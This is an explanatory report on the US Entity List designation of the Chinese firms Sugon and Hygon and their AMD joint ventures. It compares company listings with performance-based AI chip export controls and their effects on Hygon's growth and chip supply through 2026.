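# Sugon and Hygon in the debate over US export controls on AI chips

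## What are Sugon and Hygon, and why did the United States list them?

Sugon is a Chinese maker of supercomputers and servers. Hygon, whose largest shareholder is Sugon, designs server processors and accelerators, the chips that do the parallel arithmetic AI requires. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department placed both on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that can receive items covered by US export rules only if the sender gets a license. In October 2022 the United States added the advanced-chip rules, which restrict AI chips by performance, regardless of who in China is buying them. Because the two companies were restricted as named buyers for three years before the chip-wide rules began, their history can be used to compare the two methods.

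### The two companies

Sugon grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's main state research organization. A group at the academy's computing institute finished its first supercomputer, Dawning No. 1, in 1993 and founded the company in 1996 to sell such machines. The institute still controlled Sugon in 2022 through an asset-management company, according to Hygon's reply that March to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, filed under its Chinese name, 海光信息 (2022). Sugon claims on its website that it had the largest share of China's supercomputer market from 2009 to 2016, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. adds AMD partner and other Chinese tech companies to export blacklist* repeats the claim.

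Hygon, the younger company, began in October 2014 as Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment, or THATIC. It has no factory, so it pays a foundry to make the chips it designs. Its first product, the Dhyana server processor, reached the Chinese market in 2018. Dhyana uses x86, the same instruction set (the commands a processor can execute) as Intel and AMD chips. Hygon later added accelerators, which it calls deep computing units, or DCUs. Its 2025 annual report, 海光信息 (2026), gives the full name as "Deep-learning Computing Unit". DCU sales began in the second half of 2021 and brought in 239 million yuan, about a tenth of Hygon's revenue that year.

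Sugon was a customer of Hygon as well as a shareholder. TechCentral.ie's *US blacklists five Chinese supercomputer firms* (2019) reported that Sugon's PreE machine, then the world's 43rd most powerful supercomputer, ran on more than 160,000 Dhyana cores.

### The AMD joint ventures

Hygon developed Dhyana through a partnership with AMD, the American chip designer. In early 2016 they set up two companies in Chengdu, each holding a majority stake in one.

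| | Haiguang Microelectronics | Haiguang Integrated Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's share | 51% | 30% |
| Hygon's share | 49% | 70% |
| Role | Held the x86 license and managed production | Designed the finished products and sold them |
| License fees it owed AMD | $71 million | $309 million |

AMD licensed its first-generation Zen design, the basis of its own Epyc server chips, to the company it controlled. Haiguang Microelectronics had the silicon made at GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, and could sell it only to Haiguang Integrated Circuit. That second company, under Hygon's control, turned the silicon into a finished processor and sold it in China. (Press reports often call THATIC itself the joint venture. It was AMD's Chinese partner, the company now named Hygon.)

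Sources differ on the price. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* gives the usual figure of $293 million plus royalties. The fees in Hygon's reply to the stock exchange add up to $380 million and cover GPU as well as CPU technology. The GPU license matters more here than the difference in price. Although the 2019 argument was about x86 server processors, AMD had also licensed the kind of technology used to make accelerators, and Hygon later sold its DCUs through the same two ventures.

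The deal entitled AMD to one-time fees, a royalty on sales, and a share of any profit. AMD had collected most of the one-time fees by the time the US government intervened. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, its licensing revenue from the partnership was $226 million for 2016 to 2018 and another $60 million for the first quarter of 2019, close to the full $293 million reported.

### The dispute over the license

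On June 27, 2019, three days after the listing took effect, the *Wall Street Journal* published a long account of the deal under a headline about the "keys to the kingdom". Fortune (2019) reported the next day that the phrase came from Robert Spalding, a retired brigadier general and former National Security Council staffer.

Critics complained about a gap between two kinds of US review. Export controls determine whether a technology needs a license before it leaves the country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment in American businesses. An American company that takes unrestricted technology into a joint venture abroad may trigger neither. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the *Journal*'s account, Pentagon officials tried to get AMD to submit the deal to CFIUS, but AMD refused, arguing that the committee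 had no jurisdiction over joint ventures. Current and former security officials also told the *Journal* they believed AMD had created the two-company structure to sidestep US rules. AMD said, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo Australia, that it had business and technological reasons for the structure, which also served to comply with the rules. TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019) described the arrangement as a "legal grey area".

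AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin, defended the company in a statement quoted by Fortune. He said AMD had briefed the Defense and Commerce Departments and other agencies from 2015 on, and that none had objected. He said the Commerce Department had notified AMD before any transfer that the technology was not restricted. He added that the technology performed worse than other processors on the market.

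Most of this is compatible with what the critics alleged. Commerce could clear the technology under the export rules while people at the Pentagon wanted a different body to review the deal, and a deal that took advantage of a gap in the law would still comply with it. The accounts directly conflict only over whether officials objected. The *Journal*'s sources said both departments had raised security concerns, as Engadget's *AMD denies improperly sharing CPU tech with China* (2019) noted, whereas AMD said it had heard "no objections whatsoever". Even this disagreement may depend on whether a request for a CFIUS review counts as an objection.

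An industry insider argued in TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) that the alarm was misplaced. The insider said that such deals were common and that Chinese firms were passing off imports as a domestic breakthrough, so the venture did little to reduce China's dependence on American chips. This view had some basis, since Dhyana was close to a copy of AMD's Epyc, with Chinese cryptographic functions in place of the standard ones.

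But Hygon could still learn from copying AMD's design. AMD said it had put protections in place to stop anyone from misusing or reverse engineering its designs to develop later generations of processors. Hygon's reply to the exchange is hard to reconcile with that. The company described its first chip as an exercise in digesting and absorbing AMD's technology. To prepare for later generations, its engineers went through every stage of the design, replaced some of the licensed circuit blocks, changed source code and built a test platform. Hygon had a reason to play up its own competence, since the exchange had asked what original work it had done. Still, if the account is even roughly right, Hygon had little need to reverse engineer anything, because its engineers learned by working with the technology AMD had licensed.

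### The grounds for the listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, keeps the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds organizations by majority vote and must be unanimous to remove one. It can list an organization when specific facts give "reasonable cause to believe" that the organization is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

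The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry*, published on June 24, 2019, added five Chinese organizations to the list: Sugon, Hygon (which BIS spells "Higon"), the two Chengdu ventures, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to a research institute of the Chinese military. AMD held 51% of one of the five.

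BIS set the same terms for all of them. Anyone sending them an item subject to US export rules, even an ordinary one, needs a license, whether the item is exported from the United States, reexported from a third country or transferred within China. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, so it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. None of the usual license exceptions apply. Only shipments already on their way that day could go through under the old terms.

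BIS gave two reasons for listing Sugon. First, it named Sugon, the Wuxi institute and the National University of Defense Technology as the three organizations leading China's effort to build exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. Second, BIS said Sugon had publicly acknowledged a variety of military uses and users of its computers, but did not say which. BIS cited simulation of nuclear explosions only in connection with the university, which had been on the list since 2015.

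BIS found that Sugon and the Wuxi institute were involved in activities contrary to US interests, but that Hygon and the two ventures posed only a significant risk of such involvement. It based the risk finding on ownership, because Sugon owned Hygon and Hygon owned large parts of the ventures. BIS did not cite any military customers of Hygon's own.

BIS was concerned about supercomputers and the people who used them. Its notice does not mention AI, accelerators or any threshold of chip performance. BIS noted that one of the ventures designed x86 chips, but did not name AMD. Hygon had no accelerator on sale in 2019, so its AI chips came under the listing two years later only because the company that designed them was already listed.

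### Who owns Hygon

Sugon held less than half of Hygon's shares, although BIS called it the "majority owner". In the announcement of its August 2022 stock-market flotation, 海光信息 (2022) put Sugon's stake at 36.44% at the time of the notice, 32.10% just before the flotation and 27.96% after it. Sugon became the largest shareholder only in December 2018. Before that, a group of state investors from the city of Chengdu held more.

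It is harder to tell whether Sugon controlled Hygon in some looser sense, and the Shanghai exchange pressed Hygon on this. Former Sugon employees ran two of Hygon's other shareholders, an investment partnership with 12.41% and the vehicle for staff shares with 6.99%. Together with Sugon's 32.10%, these stakes total 51.5%. Hygon replied that these people had left Sugon voluntarily, that the three shareholders did not act in concert, and that nobody controlled the company; Sugon had nominated one of its eleven directors. BIS did not publish its calculation, so it is unclear whether it made a mistake or added the other two shareholders' stakes to Sugon's. BIS probably did not need to show majority ownership to find a risk, since Sugon was Hygon's largest shareholder and had built a supercomputer with Hygon's chips.

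In June 2025, Hygon filed a plan to absorb Sugon, its largest shareholder, by exchanging new Hygon shares for Sugon's, and to raise further capital (海光信息, 2025). The two companies called off the merger in December 2025 and remain separate.

### What the listing ended and what it left

The listing ended AMD's help. AMD said it had restricted sales and purchases and taken steps to prevent any transfer of technology to the listed companies, and Hygon confirmed in its IPO documents that AMD no longer provided technical services. Haiguang Microelectronics now needed a license to order chips from GlobalFoundries. By 2022 Hygon had also failed to renew its contracts with some chip-design software suppliers, and it warned investors that replacing them would cost money.

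Less obviously, the listing also affected trade between Chinese companies. In its reply to the exchange, Hygon disclosed that it had stopped selling processors to "Company D", a customer the US government had listed in 2019 and which, from the description, appears to be Sugon. Company D had been the first to buy Hygon's chips, in May 2018, but it never received samples of the second generation. Hygon's contracts also barred distributors and server makers from passing its processors directly to listed organizations. BIS's terms cover transfers within China, but it is striking that Hygon reported applying them to what seems to be its own largest shareholder.

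The listing did not affect the design Hygon already had from AMD, because an export license governs a transfer and AMD had already made this one. Hygon told investors in 2022 that nothing had so far restricted its use of the licensed technology, and that it had developed its later products from that technology by itself. The listing also did not cut off newer designs, because AMD was not going to supply any. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had said at a trade show shortly before the listing that the license covered a "single generation", TechCentral.ie reported.

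AMD kept its shares in both ventures, and at the end of 2021 Hygon's accounts still showed 58 million yuan owed to AMD in royalties on Haiguang Integrated Circuit's sales. AMD's share of the two ventures' profits that year was 226 million yuan, though neither had yet paid out anything to its owners.

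## What does listing a company stop that a rule on chips does not, and the reverse?

Under the 2019 listing, an American supplier needed a license to send Sugon an ordinary network cable, yet it could sell its fastest accelerators to any Chinese company that BIS had not named. The advanced-chip rules have required a license for those accelerators since October 2022, but unlisted companies can still buy most ordinary server parts without one.

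Sellers also need different information to comply with the two controls. A listing requires them to check the customer's name, while the chip rules require them to know how fast the chip is. That is easy for Nvidia, which designs the chips it sells, but much harder for a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. Much of what BIS has changed since 2022 was meant to address that difficulty.

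### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) limits chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step of a neural network, counts as two operations. A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for export to China.

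Nvidia's H100 accelerator performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H100 performs about half as many operations per second with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, so a designer can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different number format.

Server processors fall far below the limit in the chip rules. A 32-core chip from AMD's first Epyc generation, the design behind Hygon's Dhyana, performs roughly 1.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second. That gives it a TPP of about 40, less than 1% of the limit. The chip rules would therefore not restrict the x86 processors at the center of the 2019 argument, and only a control on the buyer could stop them.

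Under the first version of the limit, in October 2022, a chip needed a license only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because training a large model means spreading the work over many chips that constantly share results. But it also meant that designers could easily avoid the rule by slowing the link. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link of 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same arithmetic speed and a link of 400 gigabytes per second.

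The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it made the October 2023 revision because it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revision dropped the condition on link speed and added a measure of density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now falls in the same category as one above 4,800 if its density reaches 5.92. Without the density limit, a buyer could have combined several small, efficient chips to do the work of a large one.

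### Chips made outside the United States

How much the listing restricted Hygon depended on which foundries it affected. It applied to GlobalFoundries but had a much weaker effect on foundries in Taiwan or South Korea, because a listing restricts only items subject to US export rules, and in 2019 foreign-made chips often were not.

A chip made abroad for a Chinese customer came under those rules in two main ways. It was covered if controlled American parts and software made up more than 25% of its value. A foundry's American machines did not count toward the 25%, however many it used, because they were not part of the chip. The chip could also be covered by a foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made goods under US control because they were made with US technology, software or equipment. The version in force in 2019 was narrow and did not cover most commercial processors.

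BIS closed this gap for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in May 2020, but did not close it for Sugon and Hygon until October 2022, 40 months after listing them. The October rule added a "footnote 4" to the entries of 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, most of them connected with supercomputing or AI. They include Sugon, Hygon and both Chengdu ventures. A foreign chip made with the specified American technology or equipment now needs a license if one of these organizations is a party to the sale, or if the seller knows the chip will go into something that one of them makes or orders. As BIS pointed out in its 2025 notice, nobody produces advanced chips without American technology, software and tools, so such chips nearly always meet the first condition.

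Footnote 4 has no performance threshold, so even a slow chip for Hygon came under US jurisdiction in October 2022. The rule issued that month also extended US control to foreign-made chips above the performance limits for any customer in China, including unlisted companies.

### What a foundry can check

A foundry can look up Hygon's name on the list in minutes. Verifying an unfamiliar customer's claim that a chip is below the performance limits is harder. BIS said in 2025 that contracts might prevent the foundry from examining the design file, and that even with the file, its engineers might not be able to work out the chip's performance. BIS also said that another company often packages the silicon and could combine pieces that are each below the limit into a product above it.

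In October 2023 BIS added 13 Chinese developers of advanced chips to the Entity List, with the footnote 4 restriction, so that foundries could turn them away without judging their designs. It also told foundries to treat a chip with high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that accelerators use) and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the chip rule's limits.

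The January 2025 rule shifted the burden of proof. BIS presumed that any logic chip made on a certain production process, or a more advanced one, was a controlled AI chip. The foundry needed a license unless someone rebutted that presumption. *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, puts the threshold at the "16/14 nanometer node", a process generation about a decade old. The rule relied on two facts that a manufacturer can verify, the production process and the number of transistors.

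The Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the ways to do so. The designer could hold approved or authorized status with the US government. Otherwise, the foundry or one of 24 approved packaging and testing companies could verify that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Smaller designers without approved status mostly used the transistor count.

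According to 이, the US government wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting their designs into chips below the transistor limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, bars a designer from using the transistor count if it or its ultimate parent company is based in China. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. The available routes now depend on where the designer or its parent is located, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), written for the law firm's clients.

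Foundries reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that TSMC, the largest foundry, would halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below until the customer had a US license. Most Chinese designers would be limited to its 28- and 40-nanometer processes. Samsung also paused some shipments, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026). The report named Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance as Samsung customers, but the volume of the halted orders is unknown.

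### One order at four dates

Suppose a Chinese company wants a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea to make a 7-nanometer accelerator with 25 billion transistors and a TPP of 1,500, which is below every performance limit. The rules that apply depend on the date and on whether the customer is Hygon or a designer that BIS has not listed.

| Date of the order | Hygon | Unlisted designer based in China |
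|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Usually no license needed for the chip | No license needed |
| Late 2023 | License needed, with a presumption of denial | No license needed |
| Mid-2025 | License needed, with a presumption of denial | No license needed if the foundry or an approved packaging company verifies the transistor count |
| December 2026 | License needed, with a presumption of denial | License needed unless the designer has approved or authorized status |

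In 2019 the listing would have hampered Hygon's engineers more than the foundry. Hygon needed a license for American design software or circuit blocks, but a foreign foundry could usually make and ship the finished chip. By late 2023 the foundry had to refuse Hygon because it was listed, but could sell the identical chip to an unlisted competitor. Being listed put Hygon at its greatest disadvantage relative to other Chinese designers during this period, which lasted until November 2026.

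The result for the unlisted designer depends on how good its engineers are. Nvidia's A100, also a 7-nanometer chip, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimeters. Scaled down to 25 billion transistors, it would have a TPP of about 2,300 and a performance density of about 6.0, just above the limit of 5.92. Such a chip has needed a license since the revised limits took effect in November 2023, even for an unlisted buyer. Yet in 2025 the foundry could have rebutted the presumption of control by showing that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistors are easier to count than operations, but the count is only a rough guide to performance, so a skilled designer could stay under the transistor threshold with a chip that exceeds the performance density limit.

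Enforcement was also a weak point. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that a House member had called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers check their customers. The table shows what the law required of a foundry, but foundries may have done less.

### Subsidiaries and successors

A listed company can also buy through a different company. For most of the Entity List's history, a parent's restrictions did not apply to a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS named the subsidiary too, though exporters were supposed to treat the connection as a warning sign.

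BIS tried to change this with its affiliates rule of September 30, 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), the rule automatically applies the same restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed entities, directly or indirectly, with the stakes of several listed owners added together. The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, a majority-owned subsidiary of a listed company is still not subject to these restrictions unless BIS has listed it by name or another control applies.

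BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would mean 245 fewer license applications. That is few for a rule that could reach thousands of companies, but it is a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have prevented, because many exporters drop a customer rather than apply for a license.

If BIS had listed only Sugon in 2019 and relied on a 50% ownership rule for the rest, the rule would not have covered Hygon, because Sugon held 36.44% of it, by Hygon's figures. Nor would it have covered the two Chengdu ventures, whose owners were Hygon and AMD. Adding Hygon to the list by name would have brought in Haiguang Integrated Circuit, in which it held 70%, but not Haiguang Microelectronics, in which AMD held 51%. The investment vehicles run by former Sugon employees would have made no difference, because their owners were not on the list. BIS avoided these gaps in 2019 by naming Hygon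 and both ventures individually.

An affiliates rule, whether the ownership threshold is 50% or 10%, would not cover a company that former employees of a listed company start with their own money, because it has no listed owner. BIS has to find out what the new company does and then list it by name. In March 2025, BIS listed a group of Chinese server companies for supporting Sugon, including Nettrix, which press reports had linked to former Sugon staff. This was almost six years after BIS listed Sugon itself. Before the 2025 listing, an American supplier could legally sell Nettrix ordinary server parts that it could not sell to Sugon, provided it did not know that they were going on to Sugon.

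### Can a list keep up?

These delays are the main argument against relying on a list of named companies. Registering a company takes days, while BIS needs evidence and a committee vote to list one. In 2025, BIS described "persistent efforts" to get around both the chip controls and the Entity List through intermediaries and shell companies. AI accelerators are so valuable that someone will usually find it worthwhile to set up a new company to buy them.

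The argument is right about accelerators, but it makes the chip rules look more effective than they have been. Nvidia announced a chip that fell outside the 2022 limits after a month, and BIS took a year to respond. BIS then had to rewrite the rules for foundries twice. Before November 2026, US rules also did not prevent Chinese companies from renting controlled chips in foreign data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Performance limits fall behind new products and new ways of using them, much as a list falls behind new companies.

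Company listings and chip rules have also grown more alike. The chip rule BIS issued in 2022 applied regardless of which Chinese company was buying. Its November 2026 rule requires a foundry to establish where a chip designer's ultimate parent is based. A foundry that receives an order from a small company in Malaysia therefore faces much the same problem as an exporter who suspects that a buyer is a front for Sugon. BIS dealt with this partly by restricting designers across five countries, which reduces the need to identify each front company but also burdens designers there that have no Chinese connection.

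The broader rule also burdens many chips that have nothing to do with AI, because its presumption starts at 16 nanometers. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, noted the threat to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. An industry source quoted in 박's account expected the US government to license phone chips, but warned that waiting for the licenses could seriously disrupt production. The burden of a listing falls mainly on companies that BIS has at least stated a reason for listing, and on their suppliers.

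Lists are worth keeping mainly for what the chip rules leave out. As of December 2026, an unlisted Chinese designer can still order a 28-nanometer chip from TSMC and buy American server processors, while Hygon needs a license for both, under a presumption of denial. BIS can also use the Entity List to punish companies that break the chip rules, and in the November 2026 rule it threatened to list foreign companies that help others evade that rule. But if Hygon wants a foreign foundry to make an advanced accelerator, being listed matters much less than it did in 2023, because its unlisted Chinese competitors now need a license too. Hygon and its competitors all have the same reason to turn to foundries inside China, where US rules are much harder to enforce.

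## Did the listing hold the companies back or push China towards its own chips?

Hygon has grown quickly since the United States listed it. Its revenue rose from 379 million yuan in 2019 to 14.4 billion in 2025, and it has made a profit every year since 2021. The listing did not cripple the company, but Hygon might have grown faster without the listing. Demand for its chips rose over the same years because of Chinese purchasing policy, the AI boom, and US controls on the Nvidia accelerators its customers might otherwise have bought.

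### Revenue, profit and research

The figures for 2019 to 2021 come from Hygon's 2022 IPO notice. The later figures come from its 2024 and 2025 annual reports and its third-quarter report for 2026.

| | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | Research spending (billion yuan) | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.86 | 228% |
| 2020 | 1.02 | −0.04 | 1.09 | 107% |
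| 2021 | 2.31 | 0.33 | 1.58 | 69% |
| 2022 | 5.13 | 0.80 | 2.07 | 40% |
| 2023 | 6.01 | 1.26 | 2.81 | 47% |
| 2024 | 9.16 | 1.93 | 3.45 | 38% |
| 2025 | 14.38 | 2.54 | 4.57 | 32% |
| January–September 2026 | 14.95 | 2.85 | 4.47 | 30% |

In the two years after the listing, Hygon spent more on research than it earned from sales. Research spending has risen every year since, but sales have risen faster. Hygon's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 9.10 billion yuan, about one and a half times its revenue for all of 2023, according to 中财网's *海光信息全栈AI算力爆发 DCU适配头部大模型* (2026). Revenue growth then slowed from 66.5% in the first half to 45% in the third quarter. Investors had hoped for more, and the share price slumped 51%, according to Li's *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand, but growth slows* (2026).

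Sugon's revenue rose from about 9.5 billion yuan in 2019 to 14.4 billion in 2023, then fell to 13.1 billion in 2024. Inspur, China's largest server maker, more than doubled its revenue over the same period, from about 52 billion yuan to about 115 billion. For most of that time Inspur could buy American processors that Sugon could not, so Inspur's faster growth is some evidence that the listing hurt Sugon's server business. Sugon still became more profitable, helped by its stake in Hygon, and DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%* shows the trend continuing in the first half of 2026.

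### Where the demand came from

AMD's license gave Hygon a product that Chinese customers could adopt easily. Most server software runs on x86 processors, so a bank could switch from Intel to Hygon without rewriting its programs. Loongson, another Chinese processor designer, sells to many of the same state customers but uses its own instruction set. Loongson's revenue fell from about 1.2 billion yuan in 2021 to about 0.5 billion in 2024, while Hygon's quadrupled. Loongson's sales were already falling when BIS listed it in March 2023. State demand for Chinese processors was evidently not enough to make every supplier grow, and x86 compatibility is a likely reason Hygon did so much better.

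State purchasing still mattered. In December 2023 China's finance and industry ministries issued guidelines steering government agencies away from computers with Intel and AMD processors, the *Financial Times* reported in March 2024. In its 2024 annual report, Hygon attributed that year's growth partly to the rising share of Chinese products in the market. By the end of 2025, Hygon's accelerator customers included the tax administration, the customs service, local governments, several state banks and the three big telecom operators. In 2025 Hygon also recorded 257 million yuan of non-recurring government grants, equal to a tenth of its net profit.

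Hygon's third-quarter report for 2026 states that the market, rather than policy, now drives the replacement of foreign chips. This is difficult to check because a single customer bought 8.15 billion yuan of Hygon's processors in 2025, or 57% of sales in a record year. Hygon's 2025 annual report classes this buyer as a related party and attributes the volume to a "special project", but does not name the buyer or the project. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the spending came from the state.

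The AI boom has also raised sales at other Chinese chip designers. Cambricon, which makes accelerators, had revenue of 3.53 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, up 104% on a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). That was more than twice Hygon's growth rate, though from a smaller base. BIS listed Cambricon in December 2022, so both companies have shown that a Chinese designer can grow while on the Entity List. Their results don't show how fast they would have grown without the listing.

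AI's share of Hygon's sales is also unclear. The annual report combines server processors and DCUs under "high-end processors". 中财网, a Chinese financial news site, cites analysts who think DCUs have lowered the company's gross margin and infer from this that they make up a growing share of the total.

The advanced-chip rules and the listing affect Hygon in opposite ways. The listing makes it harder for Hygon to obtain design tools and manufacturing, but doesn't stop foreign rivals from selling to its customers. The advanced-chip rules cut those customers off from Nvidia's best accelerators, giving them more reason to buy Hygon's DCUs. This can explain some of Hygon's growth after the rules began in October 2022, but its revenue had already risen sixfold between 2019 and 2021. The rules also don't explain much of the demand for Hygon's server processors, since a Chinese bank that isn't on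 the Entity List can still buy Intel's.

Beijing has also kept Nvidia out. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told new state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, with the government encouraging their adoption. US controls and Chinese policy both raise that share, so the figure alone can't show how much each contributes.

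### What the listing cost

The clearest sign of harm is the delay to Sugon's exascale supercomputer. HPCwire's *Three Chinese Exascale Systems Detailed at SC21* (2021) reported that two of China's three exascale machines were running and that Sugon's was late. The two running machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, came from the other two teams that BIS had named in 2019, which were also on the Entity List.

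Being on the list was therefore not enough to stop a Chinese team from building an exascale machine. The Sunway and Tianhe teams had developed their own processors over many years, and the United States had already cut the Tianhe team off from Intel's best chips in 2015. Sugon planned to use Hygon's chips, which had depended on the American companies AMD and GlobalFoundries. This suggests that a listing does the most damage when the target still depends on American suppliers, though three machines are too few to rule out ordinary engineering trouble at Sugon.

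Hygon told investors in 2022 that the listing had "to some extent" affected its purchases of design software and circuit blocks, as well as its tape-outs, in which a finished design is sent to the foundry for its first production run. It still brought later generations to market without AMD, and by the end of 2025 it was selling its fourth generation of server processor and its third generation of DCU. How much sooner it would have done so with AMD's help is unknown.

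Hygon's revenue growth also slowed from 122% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, the first full year after BIS extended the listing to chips from foreign foundries. It recovered to 52% in 2024. Hygon could have lost its foundry and needed about a year to move production, or its government customers could have postponed their orders. The annual totals are not enough to tell which happened.

Hygon's more recent accounts show it spending heavily to secure supplies. In 2025 its costs rose 82% while its revenue rose 57%, cutting its gross margin by almost six percentage points to 57.8%. The 2025 annual report attributes this to more expensive materials and a shortage of packaging and testing capacity. Hygon's advance payments to suppliers rose from 1.24 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 5.88 billion in September 2026, and its inventory reached 8.92 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, its operations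 used 2.44 billion yuan more cash than they generated, mainly because it was stockpiling. Any fast-growing chip company might do the same during a shortage, but one on the US Entity List has more reason to pay early because it has fewer suppliers to choose from.

Hygon still warns about the listing, but less prominently. Its 2022 flotation notice covered the listing in a separate section under special risks, while its 2025 report mentions it in one clause of a paragraph about dependence on a few suppliers.

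Export controls also hurt American companies. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by the economists Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, compared US suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with other American companies, before and after the controls took effect. The affected suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and lost about $130 billion in stock-market value. They also borrowed less from banks and employed fewer people. The study found no sign that they replaced the lost business with customers in the United States or in friendly countries. It did not measure whether the listed Chinese companies became more or less innovative.

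### Who makes the chips

Hygon's growth is good evidence that China can design server processors and accelerators for its own market, but weaker evidence that it can manufacture them without foreign help. A Chinese designer can still depend on foreign foundries, chipmaking machines, design software and memory.

Hygon's 2025 annual report gives the amounts it bought from its five largest suppliers without naming them. The largest received 1.46 billion yuan, 17% of all purchases, and the second received 1.27 billion. The third and fourth are related parties. Hygon claims to have assembled a fully Chinese supply chain for packaging, but makes no such claim for fabrication.

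The name of Hygon's foundry, its production process, the proportion of chips that work and the supplier of the high-bandwidth memory in Hygon's DCUs are not public. Hygon has probably moved production to China because of the October 2022 limits on foreign foundries. SMIC, China's largest foundry, is the obvious candidate. However, Hygon could also have used chips it stockpiled earlier or a supplier that broke the rules. Hygon does not identify the source in its accounts.

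### Foundry and memory shortages

If Hygon does depend on Chinese foundries, it is competing for very little spare capacity. SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (郑, 2026) in the Chinese business newspaper *Economic Observer*. SMIC had slowed its own engineering and research runs to make room for urgent orders. Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese foundry, ran at 102.9% of its rated capacity, and its president estimated that it was turning away at least half of the orders it received.

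These figures cover whole companies, which mostly make older chips. Capacity for advanced chips is even tighter. Lin Meibing, chief analyst at the Chinese industry publication ICTIME, told Zheng that customers had already claimed almost all of China's advanced capacity for the first half of 2027. Lin expects new production lines to start adding significant output only in the second half of that year.

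New production lines need equipment, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said that popular machines now take 16 to 24 months to arrive and scarce ones take longer. He attributed the waits to foundries expanding at the same time. SMIC's capital spending fell to $1.09 billion in the third quarter because deliveries were delayed. US controls on chipmaking equipment limit what SMIC can buy, but lifting them would not immediately end an industry-wide shortage.

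Large accelerators use up this capacity fast. A foundry etches many copies of a design, called dies, onto a disc of silicon and cuts them apart. The larger the die, the fewer fit on the disc and the more likely each one is to contain a flaw. If flaws occur at random at an average rate of 0.2 per square centimeter, about 82% of dies with an area of one square centimeter will have none. For dies of eight square centimeters, roughly the size of a big accelerator, the share falls to about 20%. Manufacturers can save some flawed dies by switching off the faulty part and selling a slower chip. They can also build a processor from several small dies, as Hygon does in some designs, but this requires more of the packaging capacity that has become scarce.

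High-bandwidth memory may limit Chinese AI chips even more than advanced fabrication does, and Lin ranks it as the main bottleneck. Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have booked nearly all of the 2027 output of HBM3E, a recent generation of this memory, and the supply of the previous generation is shrinking. The United States has also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. Chinese designers are therefore looking to CXMT, the country's leading memory maker.

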